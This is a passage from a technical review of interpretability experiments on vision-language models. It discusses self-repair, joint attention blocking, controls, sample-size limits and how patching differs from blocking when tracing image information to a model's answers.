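Observing the intact model cannot replace this experiment. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the part it backs up. The experiment also has to remove that specific part. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method no longer identified the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also finds, in a vision-only model, that compensation depends on what the missing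 block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

In a multimodal model, where self-repair can happen depends on which attention edges the experimenter blocks. Blocking attention from the final position to the image leaves the text tokens unchanged, so they cannot create a new copy of the image information in response. Only the layers at the final position can compensate, for instance by attending more strongly to the text. If the question tokens are blocked from attending to the image, their later layers and all the text tokens after them can also compensate.

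To test for triggered repair at the final position, an experimenter could save what each attention head there takes from the text tokens in the intact run. They would then block the final position's attention to the image while holding the text's contribution at the saved values. Freezing whole heads would not work, because a head may read both image and text, and its saved output would bring the image content back. If the answer survives with the text's contribution frozen, what the text already supplied was enough, which means a standing copy. If the answer survives the ordinary block but fails with the text's contribution frozen, it depended on the extra reading from the text that the block triggered. A rise in the text's contribution is not enough to show a dedicated backup, because softmax renormalisation produces some rise automatically. The feed-forward modules would need their own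 comparison, as they can compensate through anti-erasure.

The multimodal blocking experiments described so far did not include this step, but Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of standing copies in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They tested seven models on questions that the models answered correctly when the image was clean and wrongly when it was blurred, noisy or darkened. While a model processed the degraded image, they replaced the states of either all image tokens or all positions after the image with those from the clean run. In early layers, only replacing the image-token states restored the correct answer, and in late layers, only replacing the states after the image did.

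In a band of layers in between, either set alone restored at least about half of the answers. The band was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 8.7 to 10.0, and 4.4 layers wide in Gemma 4 12B (the fractions come from interpolating between layers). Both sets of states came from an ordinary run on the clean image, so blocking attention had not created them. However, the later positions include the final position, so some of the copies may already have arrived there. The two sets may also restore answers to largely different questions. If each restores 60% of the answers, the overlap could be as small as 20% of all answers.

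The best candidate for triggered repair in a multimodal model is in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025). When the researchers blocked attention inside the image encoder of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, object parts still became identifiable at the image tokens, but in later layers of the language model than usual. The more encoder layers they blocked, the later this happened. The paper attributes the delay to the language model rebuilding the missing context. But the language model may add the same context even when nothing is blocked, and this would go unnoticed because the encoder has already supplied it.

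The same uncertainty applies to the coloured squares of Cui and colleagues, where Qwen2-VL-7B still did better than chance without the encoder's order information. Here too, it could help to remove that information again while freezing what the language model's layers add to the squares' tokens at its values from the intact run. If accuracy then fell to chance, the remaining performance would have come from those layers reacting to the loss. If it did not, what they add in an ordinary run would have been enough.

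## Joint blocking, controls and sample size

Freezing a backup shows whether it reacts to a cut, but only if the experimenter knows where the backup is. To find it, they can block two routes separately and then together. If neither single block changes the answer but the joint block does, each route was enough without the other. If the joint block doesn't change the answer either, the model may use neither route, or it may have a third.

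Let $L_A$ be the loss from blocking route A, $L_B$ the loss from blocking route B, and $L_{AB}$ the loss from blocking both, all on the same questions. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

$$I = L_{AB} - (L_A + L_B)$$

If the model never uses A, blocking A causes no loss whether or not B is blocked, so $L_A = 0$, $L_{AB} = L_B$ and the interaction is zero. If A and B are copies, both single losses are zero and the interaction equals the joint loss. In the two-token models described earlier, the interaction computed from the margins is 8 in the OR model, −8 in the XOR model, and 0 in the other two.

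However, the result depends on the measure. In the sum model, blocking one token leaves the answer right and blocking both leaves the model guessing, so the interaction is positive in accuracy but zero in margin. A positive interaction in accuracy therefore shows that either route is enough for the right answer, but not that the routes carry copies. Accuracy also has a floor, which can make the interaction negative without any synergy. If guessing gives 25%, two blocks that each lower accuracy by 60 points can lower it by at most 75 together, so the interaction is −45 or lower.

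### The letter inside the star

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran several joint blocks on Qwen3-VL-8B. They drew strips of four panels, where each panel had a different shape with a letter inside it, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". They started the reply with "Answer:", which made the colon the final position. The seven tokens between "star" and the colon are the question mark, some template tokens and the word "Answer".

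Other experiments in the paper indicate that the model determines which panel to look at when it reaches the word "star", and that attention heads at the colon later use that panel's location to read the letter. To find out how the location reaches the colon, the team blocked attention to "star" from different positions. They used 500 pairs of images and kept only questions that the intact model answered correctly.

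| Positions that could not attend to "star" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The seven tokens in between | 90.6% |
| The colon and the seven tokens | 25.3% |
| Control: the same eight positions, with the token before "star" hidden instead | 99.9% |

The single losses are 0.3 and 9.4 points and the joint loss is 74.7, so the interaction is 65.0 points, accurate to about 3 points if the errors in the three figures are independent. All the answers were correct before blocking, so the single blocks together made at most 9.7% of them wrong, and at least 65% became wrong only under the joint block.

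The remaining 25.3% is about what random guessing among the four letters would give. The joint block seems to have removed all the information available at the colon about which panel the question referred to, so there is no sign of a third route.

The team found the same pattern when they hid the image instead of the word "star". Blocking all heads at the colon from attending to the image left 98.5% of answers correct, and blocking the seven tokens in between left 96.4%. Blocking the seven tokens together with only 32 of the model's 1,152 heads at the colon, the ones the team had identified as reading the letter, left 2.6%. Blocking the 32 heads alone lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops, or 97.4 − 11.8 − 3.6 = 82.0 points. The floor is lower here because the model may still have information about which panel is relevant but has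 none about what the panel contains, and the images used 21 different letters.

Blocking attention from the final position to the image therefore gave a nearly null result, although the answer depended on the image. The seven tokens had also picked up the letter from the image, and blocking the colon's attention does not affect them. The joint block does not show whether the colon normally gets the letter from these tokens or does so only when its attention to the image is blocked. Distinguishing the two cases would require freezing the text's contribution.

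Blocking 32 heads at the colon reduced accuracy more than blocking all of them (88.2% against 98.5% correct), although the full block removes strictly more information. Perhaps the remaining heads brought in content from the wrong panels, which competed with the copy in the text. Whatever the cause, missing information does not explain all of the 11.8-point loss.

In another version of the task, the strip has six panels, four of them with the requested shape, and the model lists the letters of those four, separated by commas. Blocking the first letter's token from attending to the image left 91.4% of second answers unchanged, blocking the comma after it left 98.6%, and blocking both left 18.2%. The interaction is 71.8 points, meaning that blocking both tokens reduced the share of unchanged answers by that much more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

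Gandikota and colleagues conclude that information about which panel the last letter came from can reach the comma in two ways. The joint block probably did more than remove that information. When the team blocked the comma from attending to the first letter's token, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases, as expected if it had lost its place in the list. It never repeated the letter under the joint block, which more likely kept the model from reading the next letter.

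Routes can also duplicate each other across layers. Blocking the comma's attention to the first letter's token in layers 0 to 24 left 96.9% of answers correct, as did blocking it in layers 20 to 35, but blocking it in all layers left only 27.4% correct. The protocol in *VLA-Trace* treats a large loss from the full block and small losses from partial blocks as a sign of a distributed pathway. Such a pathway could consist of copies in different layers or small contributions that add up. Here the losses from the two partial blocks total 6.2 points, compared with 72.6 for the full block, so the unblocked layers were enough in each case, though accuracy doesn't measure how much margin they supplied.

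For Salazar and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B, the accuracy without any image can roughly substitute for a joint block, although removing the image also changes the prompt. On synthetic questions about where a shape was, the model scored 100%. Hiding the image from either the final position or the text tokens alone did not change the score, but removing the image lowered it to 24%, so the interaction is 76 points. On questions about the relation between two objects in a COCO photograph, the model scored 76.8%. Hiding the image from the final position raised the score by 1.6 points, hiding it from the text tokens lowered the score by 27.5, and removing it lowered the score by 40.2. The interaction is 14.3 points, so most of the image's effect on these questions depended on the route through the text.

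### Nested blocks

An experimenter can also start with one position and add others step by step. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues did this in *Back to the Question* (2026) to find out how irrelevant images mislead a model. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image and added five images irrelevant to the question. An answer counted as right only if the model answered correctly under every rotation of the answer options. The extra images turned 2,323 right answers wrong and left 4,118 right.

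The team then blocked attention to the irrelevant images and counted how many of the 2,323 questions the model got right again.

| Positions that could not attend to the irrelevant images | Repaired, layers 9–17 blocked | Right answers broken, layers 9–17 blocked | Repaired, all 28 layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final position | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| All text after the images, including the final position | 47% | 5% | 57% |
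| Every position outside the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% | 76% |

Blocking attention to the irrelevant images from the final position alone made almost no difference, while blocking it from the whole text made a large one. The interference may come almost entirely through the other text tokens, or it may also come through the final position, with either route enough to make the answer wrong. Nested blocks cannot separate these explanations because they measure $L_A$ and $L_{AB}$ but not $L_B$. Measuring $L_B$ would require blocking all the text except the final position. If that also repaired 47%, attention from the final position to the irrelevant images would not matter.

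The largest block repaired 92% of the questions that the text block had repaired. The remaining 8%, about 4% of all the questions that the extra images had spoiled, stayed wrong, so a larger block can undo some of the benefit of a smaller one.

Huynh and colleagues also tried a mask that stops every image from attending to anything before it. In the same layers, this mask corrected only 10% of the wrong answers and broke 57% of the right ones. They take the contrast with the text block as evidence that the interference passes through the text. But the mask also hid the first position in the prompt, which is an attention sink, from all images, including the relevant one. Losing the sink may account for some of the damage.

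### Single heads and groups of heads

Attention heads at the same position can also be redundant with one another. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked "What color is a strawberry usually?". They used activation patching to find the heads that help the model answer from memory ("red"). They then set those heads' outputs at the final position to zero, one at a time and all together, and counted how often the answer changed.

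| Model | Heads in the group | Answers changed by the most effective single head | Answers changed by the group | Share of the group's changes that no single head produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% | 35.3% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the percentages correspond to 145 changed answers out of 212. Of those 145 answers, 124 did not change when any one head was removed on its own. Testing heads only one at a time would therefore have missed most of the group's effect in this model, but much less of it in PaliGemma, where one head accounted for 60% of the changes.

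Lietzow and colleagues describe this as redundancy, but their logits suggest that it may be closer to the sum model. Removing one head often left the answer unchanged but still lowered the remembered colour's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. If the heads had been perfect copies, the margin would not have moved. Comparing the margin lost when the whole group is removed with the sum of the single-head losses would show how much the heads duplicate each other.

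### Too many combinations

With $n$ routes there are $2^n$ possible combinations of blocks, which is more than a million for 20 text tokens. Testing only pairs would still take 165,600 tests for the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, and it can miss redundancy. If three tokens hold copies of the same information, blocking any two leaves the third, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. It is usually more practical to start by blocking every suspected route and then reopen the routes in groups.

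Another shortcut is to block random combinations and fit a regression. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* applies this to heads, after finding that in LLaVA-1.5-7B no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. The researchers repeatedly replaced the image information in many heads at once with an average. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which heads were intact:

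$$\hat\pi(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

Here $x$ has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each ablated one, and $\theta$ contains one coefficient per head. This method can detect copies because a head's copies are also ablated in some of the runs. If we apply it to the OR model and block each token half the time, the average margin is 8 when A is readable and 4 when it is not, so A gets a coefficient of 4. Blocking A alone would have given an estimate of zero.

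The sum model also gives A a coefficient of 4, so we can't use the coefficients to distinguish copies from parts. We can use the fit, because the regression explains all the variance in the sum model but only two thirds of it in the OR model. In the ten models that the researchers tested, the regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average. The rest could come from interaction, noise or both.

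The same study has more direct evidence of redundancy. The researchers counted how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 80% of the normalised logit, and how many they had to ablate to bring it below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

### Random groups and positive controls

Larger blocks remove more attention sinks and disturb the hidden states more, so a joint block may change the answer through its size alone.

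The usual control is to block a random group of the same size. Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 heads that carry the location of the correct panel to the colon. Blocking these heads from attending to the text left 7.8% of answers correct, while blocking 16 random heads from the same layers left 99.8% correct, so neither the number of heads nor their depth can explain the drop. But 7.8% is far below the 25% expected if the model had lost only the location. The block covered all of the text, so the heads may also have lost access to the letter stored in the tokens in between.

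Matching the number of heads or tokens is not always enough, because the effect of a block also depends on how much attention the blocked tokens received. Ideally, the random group should have received about the same amount. For image tokens, the shape of the group matters too. Random patches scattered over the picture leave most of every object visible, so a connected region of the same size elsewhere is a fairer comparison for an object's patches.

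A single random group is also only one example. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of removing directions from a model's hidden states, compares each removal with 500 random ones. If $k$ of $N$ random removals do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.002 with 500 random removals, 0.05 with 19, and 0.5 with one. A single random removal can still be convincing if the contrast is as large as 7.8% against 99.8%, but it provides little evidence of a difference of a few percentage points.

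The experimenter should also choose the heads on one set of questions and test them on another, because the heads that rank highest in any sample do so partly by chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does this for a model with 144 heads. On new data, removing the five top-ranked heads did more damage than 1,000 random draws from each of two matched control distributions (p = 0.001 for both). But when the test was how much more the removal damaged the target task than unrelated arithmetic, the chosen heads were hardly distinguishable from random ones (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun). The chosen heads clearly mattered to the model, but perhaps not for that task in particular.

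Lietzow and colleagues made a similar check by removing the same heads under a different question, "What color is this strawberry here?". This changed 0.8% to 7.5% of answers in five models, compared with 68% to 96% under the question about the usual colour. The models could evidently still name colours without those heads.

Random groups protect against false positives. A null result needs a positive control, an intervention that should change the output if the experiment works. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a method for checking what a text model's internal features do. For each feature, the paper removed a direction chosen to affect the prediction of a particular word and recorded whether the method detected the removal. In the small model Pythia-160M, the method detected 79% of removals at layer 4 and all of them at layer 8. At layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410M,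 it detected only 7%. But in 93% of the cases there, the removal had hurt the prediction of the chosen word less than prediction elsewhere. The 7% is therefore not a fair measure of the method's sensitivity, because the control had failed.

In a nested series, the largest block can serve as the positive control. Huynh and colleagues' largest block repaired 56% of the wrong answers in layers 9 to 17. An experiment in these layers can therefore detect repairs, which makes it informative that blocking the final position repaired only 3%. In layers 18 to 27, the largest block repaired only 7%, so a null result for a smaller block there would be weak evidence about which positions carry the interference.

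### How much a null result rules out

Suppose a block changes none of 100 answers. The true rate of change could still be above zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent questions would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 questions the limit is about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300. Resampling, a common way to compute error margins, does not reveal this limit, because if no answer changed in the sample, none will change in any resample, and the interval will have zero width. For example, Gandikota and colleagues report 100.0 ± 0.0% for blocking ten random heads from attending to the image, but with 500 pairs, the true rate of affected pairs could be as high as 0.6%.

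Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that blocking had no effect than unchanged answers are, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Blocking the final position in Huynh and colleagues' experiment repaired 3% of 2,323 questions and broke 2% of 4,118. About 75 results changed in each direction, so accuracy over these questions hardly moved. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports the same kind of hidden flips when researchers add irrelevant context to language models' prompts.

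If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The error depends on the number of flips, which many papers don't report. If Abhinandan and colleagues' change of 0.000 on 250 items came from five flips in each direction, its 95% interval would run from about −2.5 to +2.5 points.

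Large differences can go undetected in small samples. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their experiment on strange pictures, such as a snowman in the desert, but only 21 were usable for the model LLaVA-NeXT. Removing the heads changed 8 answers that relied on memory (38%) and 3 that relied on the picture (14%). McNemar's test compares this split with 11 tosses of a fair coin, which would come out at least as uneven about 23% of the time (p = 0.227), so the difference could easily be due to chance. For PaliGemma 3B, the split was 10 to 2 in 17 pictures (p = 0.039).

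Researchers can calculate in advance how large an effect must be for their experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failed tool calls, includes this calculation for its control experiments. With 114 pairs of runs, an effect had to be about 17 to 19 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The observed differences were all below 3 points, but the paper rightly does not conclude that the conditions were equivalent.

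More data does not help if the measure is too coarse. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), researchers made a small edit to the internal states of three text models and compared the text the models generated. They also made one deliberately large edit to confirm that the text could change at all. For Qwen3-8B, the measured effect of the small edit was exactly zero in 2,975 of 2,988 test cases. The researchers attribute this to the edit rarely being strong enough to change which token had the highest score, and they do not treat it as evidence of no effect. For attention blocking, the logit margin avoids most of this problem.

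### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that a block has no effect. A large p-value means only that the evidence against this hypothesis is weak, which may be because the sample is small. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some limit $\delta$ in either direction, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller. The researcher has to choose $\delta$ before seeing the results. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of $\delta$ and one against a gain of $\delta$. At the 5% level, both tests reject their null hypotheses if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

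Two hypothetical experiments show how sample size affects the test when the limit is 2 points. In the first, blocking attention on 500 questions turns 6 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Accuracy changes by −0.4 points, and the test succeeds because the 90% interval, about −1.4 to +0.6, is within the limit. In the second, blocking attention on 100 questions turns 2 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the test fails because the interval runs from about −3.3 to +3.3.

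The total effect gives a sensible scale for the limit. A change of two points may be negligible if removing the image lowers the score by 75 points, but not if it lowers it by 4. When the measure is the logit margin, the researcher can set the limit as a share of the intact margin, for example 5%.

Passing an equivalence test does not rule out redundancy. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the colon from attending to "star", the loss was 0.3 points with an error of 0.4, within a limit of one point, yet the joint block produced a loss of 74.7 points. A researcher can test whether the model uses route A at all by comparing the effect of blocking B alone with that of blocking A and B together. If the two results are equivalent and B includes every route that could replace A, a copy of A's information cannot explain why blocking A has no effect.

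## Necessary, used and sufficient: where patching and blocking disagree

A researcher who says that a model relies on a route from the image to the answer may mean one of three things. The route may be necessary, so that the model cannot answer correctly without it. The model may use the route, so that in an ordinary run the answer comes from what the route delivers. Or the route may be sufficient, so that it gives the right answer even if every other route is empty. Salazar and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, test each claim with a different experiment:

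| Claim about a route | Experiment | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs it | Block attention along it | Accuracy falls |
| The model normally uses it | Paired patching: make it carry information from a second image | The answer follows the second image |
| It is enough alone | Corrupted patching: replace the image with noise and restore only what the route carried | The right answer returns |

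A route can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the final position gets the colour of a car directly from the image tokens, and the question tokens hold a copy that the model would use only if the direct pathway were blocked. The direct pathway is then used and sufficient but not necessary, and the text-mediated pathway is only sufficient. When LLaVA-1.5 gives the coordinates of an object, both routes seem to be necessary and neither seems to be sufficient.

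Work on text-only models already distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results depend on the direction of the patch. Copying states from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If a component C works whenever A or B does, the first test detects both A and B, and the second detects neither. Paired patching uses two ordinary images, with no corrupted run, to test which of two conflicting sources the model follows.

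### Three tasks and two kinds of patching

Salazar and colleagues chose three tasks. In recognition, the model names an object ("What is the shape of the object in the image?"). In relations, it says where one object is relative to another, and in localization, it says where an object is in the picture. Each task has a synthetic version with 400 images of coloured shapes on a white background. Each also has a natural version, with 146 photographs for recognition, 1,846 questions for relations and 3,407 for localization. The recognition photographs come with the questions that Neo and colleagues collected, such as "What is the person holding?", and the model's reply again starts with "It is a".

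The main model is Qwen3-VL-4B. It answered every synthetic question correctly, and on the natural ones it got 97.9% right for recognition, 85.1% for relations and 55.7% for localization. When the image was replaced with a black one, it scored about 25% on the synthetic tasks and between 10% and 26% on the natural ones. An answer counts as correct if the right word scores highest among a fixed list of valid answers, even if a word outside the list scores higher.

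For paired patching, the researchers used two images with different correct answers to the same question. In the synthetic pairs, only the relevant feature changes, such as the shape or its position. For relations and localization in photographs, the second image is the mirror image of the first, which turns "left" into "right". For recognition, the second image is a photograph of a different object. The researchers kept only pairs where the model answered the question correctly for both images.

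They ran the model on the second image and saved the states of the text tokens in every layer. Then they ran it on the first image and overwrote the text tokens' states with the saved ones. The final position could now read one answer from the image tokens and another from the text tokens.

They also patched one layer at a time, and measured the result with a restoration score. The score tracks the probability of the second image's correct answer. Let $p_{\text{first}}$ be that probability when the model sees the first image, $p_{\text{second}}$ when it sees the second, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ when it sees the first image with patched states. Then

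$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{first}}}$$

For example, the model might give "right" a probability of 0.02 for the original photograph and 0.92 for its mirror image. If patching raises the probability for the original from 0.02 to 0.47, the score is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as showing the mirror image. The researchers set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

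In corrupted patching, researchers give the model an image of random pixels and replace the states of its text tokens with those from an ordinary run on the real image. The image tokens contain nothing about the real image, so if the model still answers correctly more often than chance, the information must have come from the text states.

### Recognition and relations

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The blocking columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the block covers all layers. The last column includes only questions the model answered correctly with the real image.

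| Task | Answer followed the image, not the patched text | Image hidden from the final position | Image hidden from the text tokens | Correct from text states alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition, natural | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, synthetic | 2.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
| Relations, natural | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
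| Localization, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localization, natural | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

In recognition, patching and blocking appear to contradict each other. Patching suggests that the model takes the object's name from the image tokens. When the text tokens carried a different object from the image, the model named the object in the image in all 200 synthetic pairs and 59 of the 61 natural ones. Patching the text in any single layer had no effect, while patching the image tokens had a strong effect until late in the network. But accuracy did not fall when the final position was blocked from reading the image. On photographs it rose by 1.4 points, a difference of two questions. The text states alone were enough for 82% of the answers on photographs and all of them on synthetic images.

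The blocking result alone is not enough to conclude that the final position takes nothing from the image, nor is paired patching alone enough to conclude that the text tokens contain nothing about the object. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* cites Salazar and colleagues when it warns that a knockout loss of zero does not show that image information is absent or unused.

In the natural recognition results, 2 of 61 pairs followed the text, but the sample is small and the true share could be as high as about 11%. No natural pairs followed the text in two larger versions of the model (73 pairs with 8 billion parameters and 56 with 32 billion), which makes a large share unlikely.

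For relations, by contrast, 91.4% of the answers on photographs followed the text, and hiding the image from the text tokens lowered accuracy by 34.9 points, about three fifths of the 58.7-point drop caused by giving the model a black image. The layer-by-layer results show the information moving from the image tokens to the text tokens and then to the final position, since patching these changes the answer in early, middle and late layers respectively.

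On synthetic relations, the answer followed the text in 98% of pairs, yet hiding the image from the text tokens lowered the score by only 10.5 of a possible 75 points. Salazar and colleagues mostly discuss the text as a fallback for the direct pathway. Here the direct pathway seems to be the fallback, since the model normally follows the text but can usually do without it. The same block lowered InternVL3.5-4B's score by 37 points, so models differ in how well they can do without the text.

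Localization followed the image on synthetic pictures and the text on photographs. The researchers suggest that a photograph contains other objects, so the model first has to find the one in the question. A picture with a single shape requires no search. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also infer from their blocking experiments that models first identify an object and then locate it. The search explanation is plausible, but photographs and synthetic images differ in many other ways. A simple test would be to add a few distracting shapes to the synthetic images.

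The main pattern held in the other models, with some exceptions. InternVL3.5-4B had lower restoration scores but the same split between tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text for localization even on synthetic images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 79.5% of synthetic relation answers followed the text, compared with 98% in the 4B version and 100% in the 32B version.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Salazar and colleagues argue that earlier studies found different routes mainly because they studied different tasks. Two studies that used patching support this well.

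Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked models whether one object in a photograph was to the left or right of another. They swapped the models' internal states between each photograph and its mirror image. Swapping the image tokens affected the answer in the early layers, and swapping the text tokens had a growing effect in later layers. Swapping only the words that named the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. They also extracted directions that encode an object's position and added them to the state of the object's name. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of about 64% of left/right preferences, while random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%. The text tokens evidently carry the positions that the models compare.

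Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square next to another square, a task Salazar and colleagues count as recognition. In one experiment, they replaced the state of Qwen2-VL-7B's final position with its state from another run, which had different colours in the image and a different direction in the question. Replacing it in layers 0 to 19 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the replacement made the model name the colour that the original image had in the position the other run's question asked about. After layer 22, the model gave the colour from the other run's image. The final position therefore represents which square to report before it represents that square's colour. This is consistent with the model looking up the colour in the image tokens late in the network, but this experiment alone does not rule out a lookup from a copy of the colours in the text tokens.

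The disagreement over direct flow is harder to resolve. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found almost none, while Neo and colleagues found a clear flow. Both teams blocked attention, so the difference between necessity and use cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell in only one study. The teams also asked different questions, which explains part of the disagreement. Three of the six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used list the possible answers, and Salazar and colleagues found that listing them makes the text more important even for recognition. A fourth type tests localization by asking where something is in a photograph.

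Neo and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5-7B does not fit. The model lost a third of its performance when just the object and its surroundings were hidden from the final position, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B lost nothing on the same kind of question when the entire image was hidden. Salazar and colleagues report no blocking results for LLaVA on those photographs. On synthetic shapes, LLaVA lost only 0.5 points when the final position could not read the image. Perhaps its text tokens encode one plain shape on a white background but often fail to encode an object that covers 2–4% of a photograph. If so, corrupted patching in LLaVA should fail on roughly the same photographs that the block did.

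Kaduri and colleagues found that photo descriptions generated without direct access to the image kept the main objects but lost many details. That result fits this account, because a copy in the text that is sufficient to name one object may be far from sufficient to describe a whole scene.

### Is the model rerouting?

Salazar and colleagues describe the recognition results as rerouting, in which the model switches to the text when an experimenter cuts the direct pathway. The term can mislead, because the text already held the visual information and the cut did not send it there. The cut leaves the text tokens unchanged, and in corrupted patching, the text states that recover the answer come from an ordinary run with no blocking.

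The final position might still turn to the text only when it cannot read the image, as in triggered repair. Or the text could be a standing copy, which the final position always adds to what it gets from the image. Here are the logit margins for two imaginary models, where a positive number favours the answer that the first image supports:

| Experiment | Adds both sources | Switches to the text only if needed |
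|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 |
| Text states from the second image | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 |
| Image hidden from the final position | 3 | 3 |
| Noise image, original text states | 3 | 3 |

Both models reproduce the recognition results. Their answers follow the image when the sources conflict, and stay correct both when the final position cannot attend to the image and when only the text remains. But the first model never switches between sources, because its text tokens contribute 3 in every experiment and paired patching only reverses the direction of that contribution.

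The restoration score hardly distinguishes the two models. If they choose between two answers, a margin of 5 gives the second answer a probability of 0.7%, and a margin of 8 gives it 0.03%, so both scores round to 0.01 or less. The margins distinguish the models much better, because patching lowers the first model's margin from 11 to 5 and leaves the second model's at 8.

Paired patching identifies the source that prevails when two conflict, but the model may also use other sources. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, for example, the background prevailed over the coloured squares' own tokens when the two conflicted, but those tokens affected the answer once the encoder's information about order was gone. Salazar and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, and explain that the text does not override the image because the two carry competing information. They regard the text as a secondary source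 while the direct pathway is available. That description fits both imaginary models. Measuring the margins in paired patching, or freezing the text's contribution during the block, would help distinguish them.

Salazar and colleagues also call their result a stronger form of the backup behaviour known from text-only models, because their models kept their accuracy while the earlier models compensated only partially. But the Hydra effect's 70% is a share of a logit, not accuracy. A vision-language model that recovered 70% of a large logit margin would usually keep all of its accuracy too. Without margins for the recognition task, there is no good evidence that vision-language models compensate more completely.

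### Unusual images and awkward scores

An image of random pixels is unlike most images a model sees in training. With the noise image alone, Qwen3-VL-4B's most likely next word was "now" in all 400 synthetic localization cases. The text states might therefore have more influence here than they would with a normal image. Salazar and colleagues advise caution with corrupted images for this reason.

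They also repeated the experiment with plain black and plain white images. Accuracy changed by about a point at most on relations and localization in photographs. On recognition, it rose from 81.9% with noise to 91.7% with either colour, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 144. At least that part of the shortfall came from the noise, not from information missing from the text tokens.

The white image is an especially good control for the synthetic tasks because the shapes were drawn on white, so it is nearly the same picture without the shapes. The text states still recovered every answer with this control. A comparable control for photographs would be the same scene without the object.

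A different problem affects synthetic localization, where the text states alone gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score of only 0.08. The two measures differ because the model often answered "center", which was not a valid answer. In ordinary runs it answered "center" for 184 of the 400 images and "left" or "right" for the other 216. When it had to answer from the text states, it answered "center" for 399. The correct direction always scored highest of the four valid answers, so the text states held enough information to rank the directions, but not enough to reproduce the model's normal answers. The text-mediated pathway is therefore sufficient here as measured by accuracy, but not by restoration score.

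The preference for "center" may also make the restoration score unreliable in paired patching. If the model gives the correct direction a very low probability for both images, the score's denominator is close to zero, and tiny changes can produce large values. Kang and colleagues found such large values in a control experiment. They used a similar ratio for image pairs that differed in colour but not in left and right, so the correct answer was the same for both images, and the ratio ranged from about −20 to 20. Salazar and colleagues limit the score to values between 0 and 1, which hides these swings but does not remove the cause. Their all-layer results are safer because they only count which answer had the highest probability.

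### What both images have in common

LLaVA-1.5-7B produced the most puzzling result in the study. In paired patching, it followed the image on recognition, like the other models, so it apparently used the direct route from the image to the final position rather than the route through the text tokens. But the route through the text tokens turned out to be indispensable. When the researchers hid the image from those tokens, accuracy on synthetic recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly the model's score without an image, even though the final position could still read every image token. Hiding the image from the final position lowered accuracy by only half a point.

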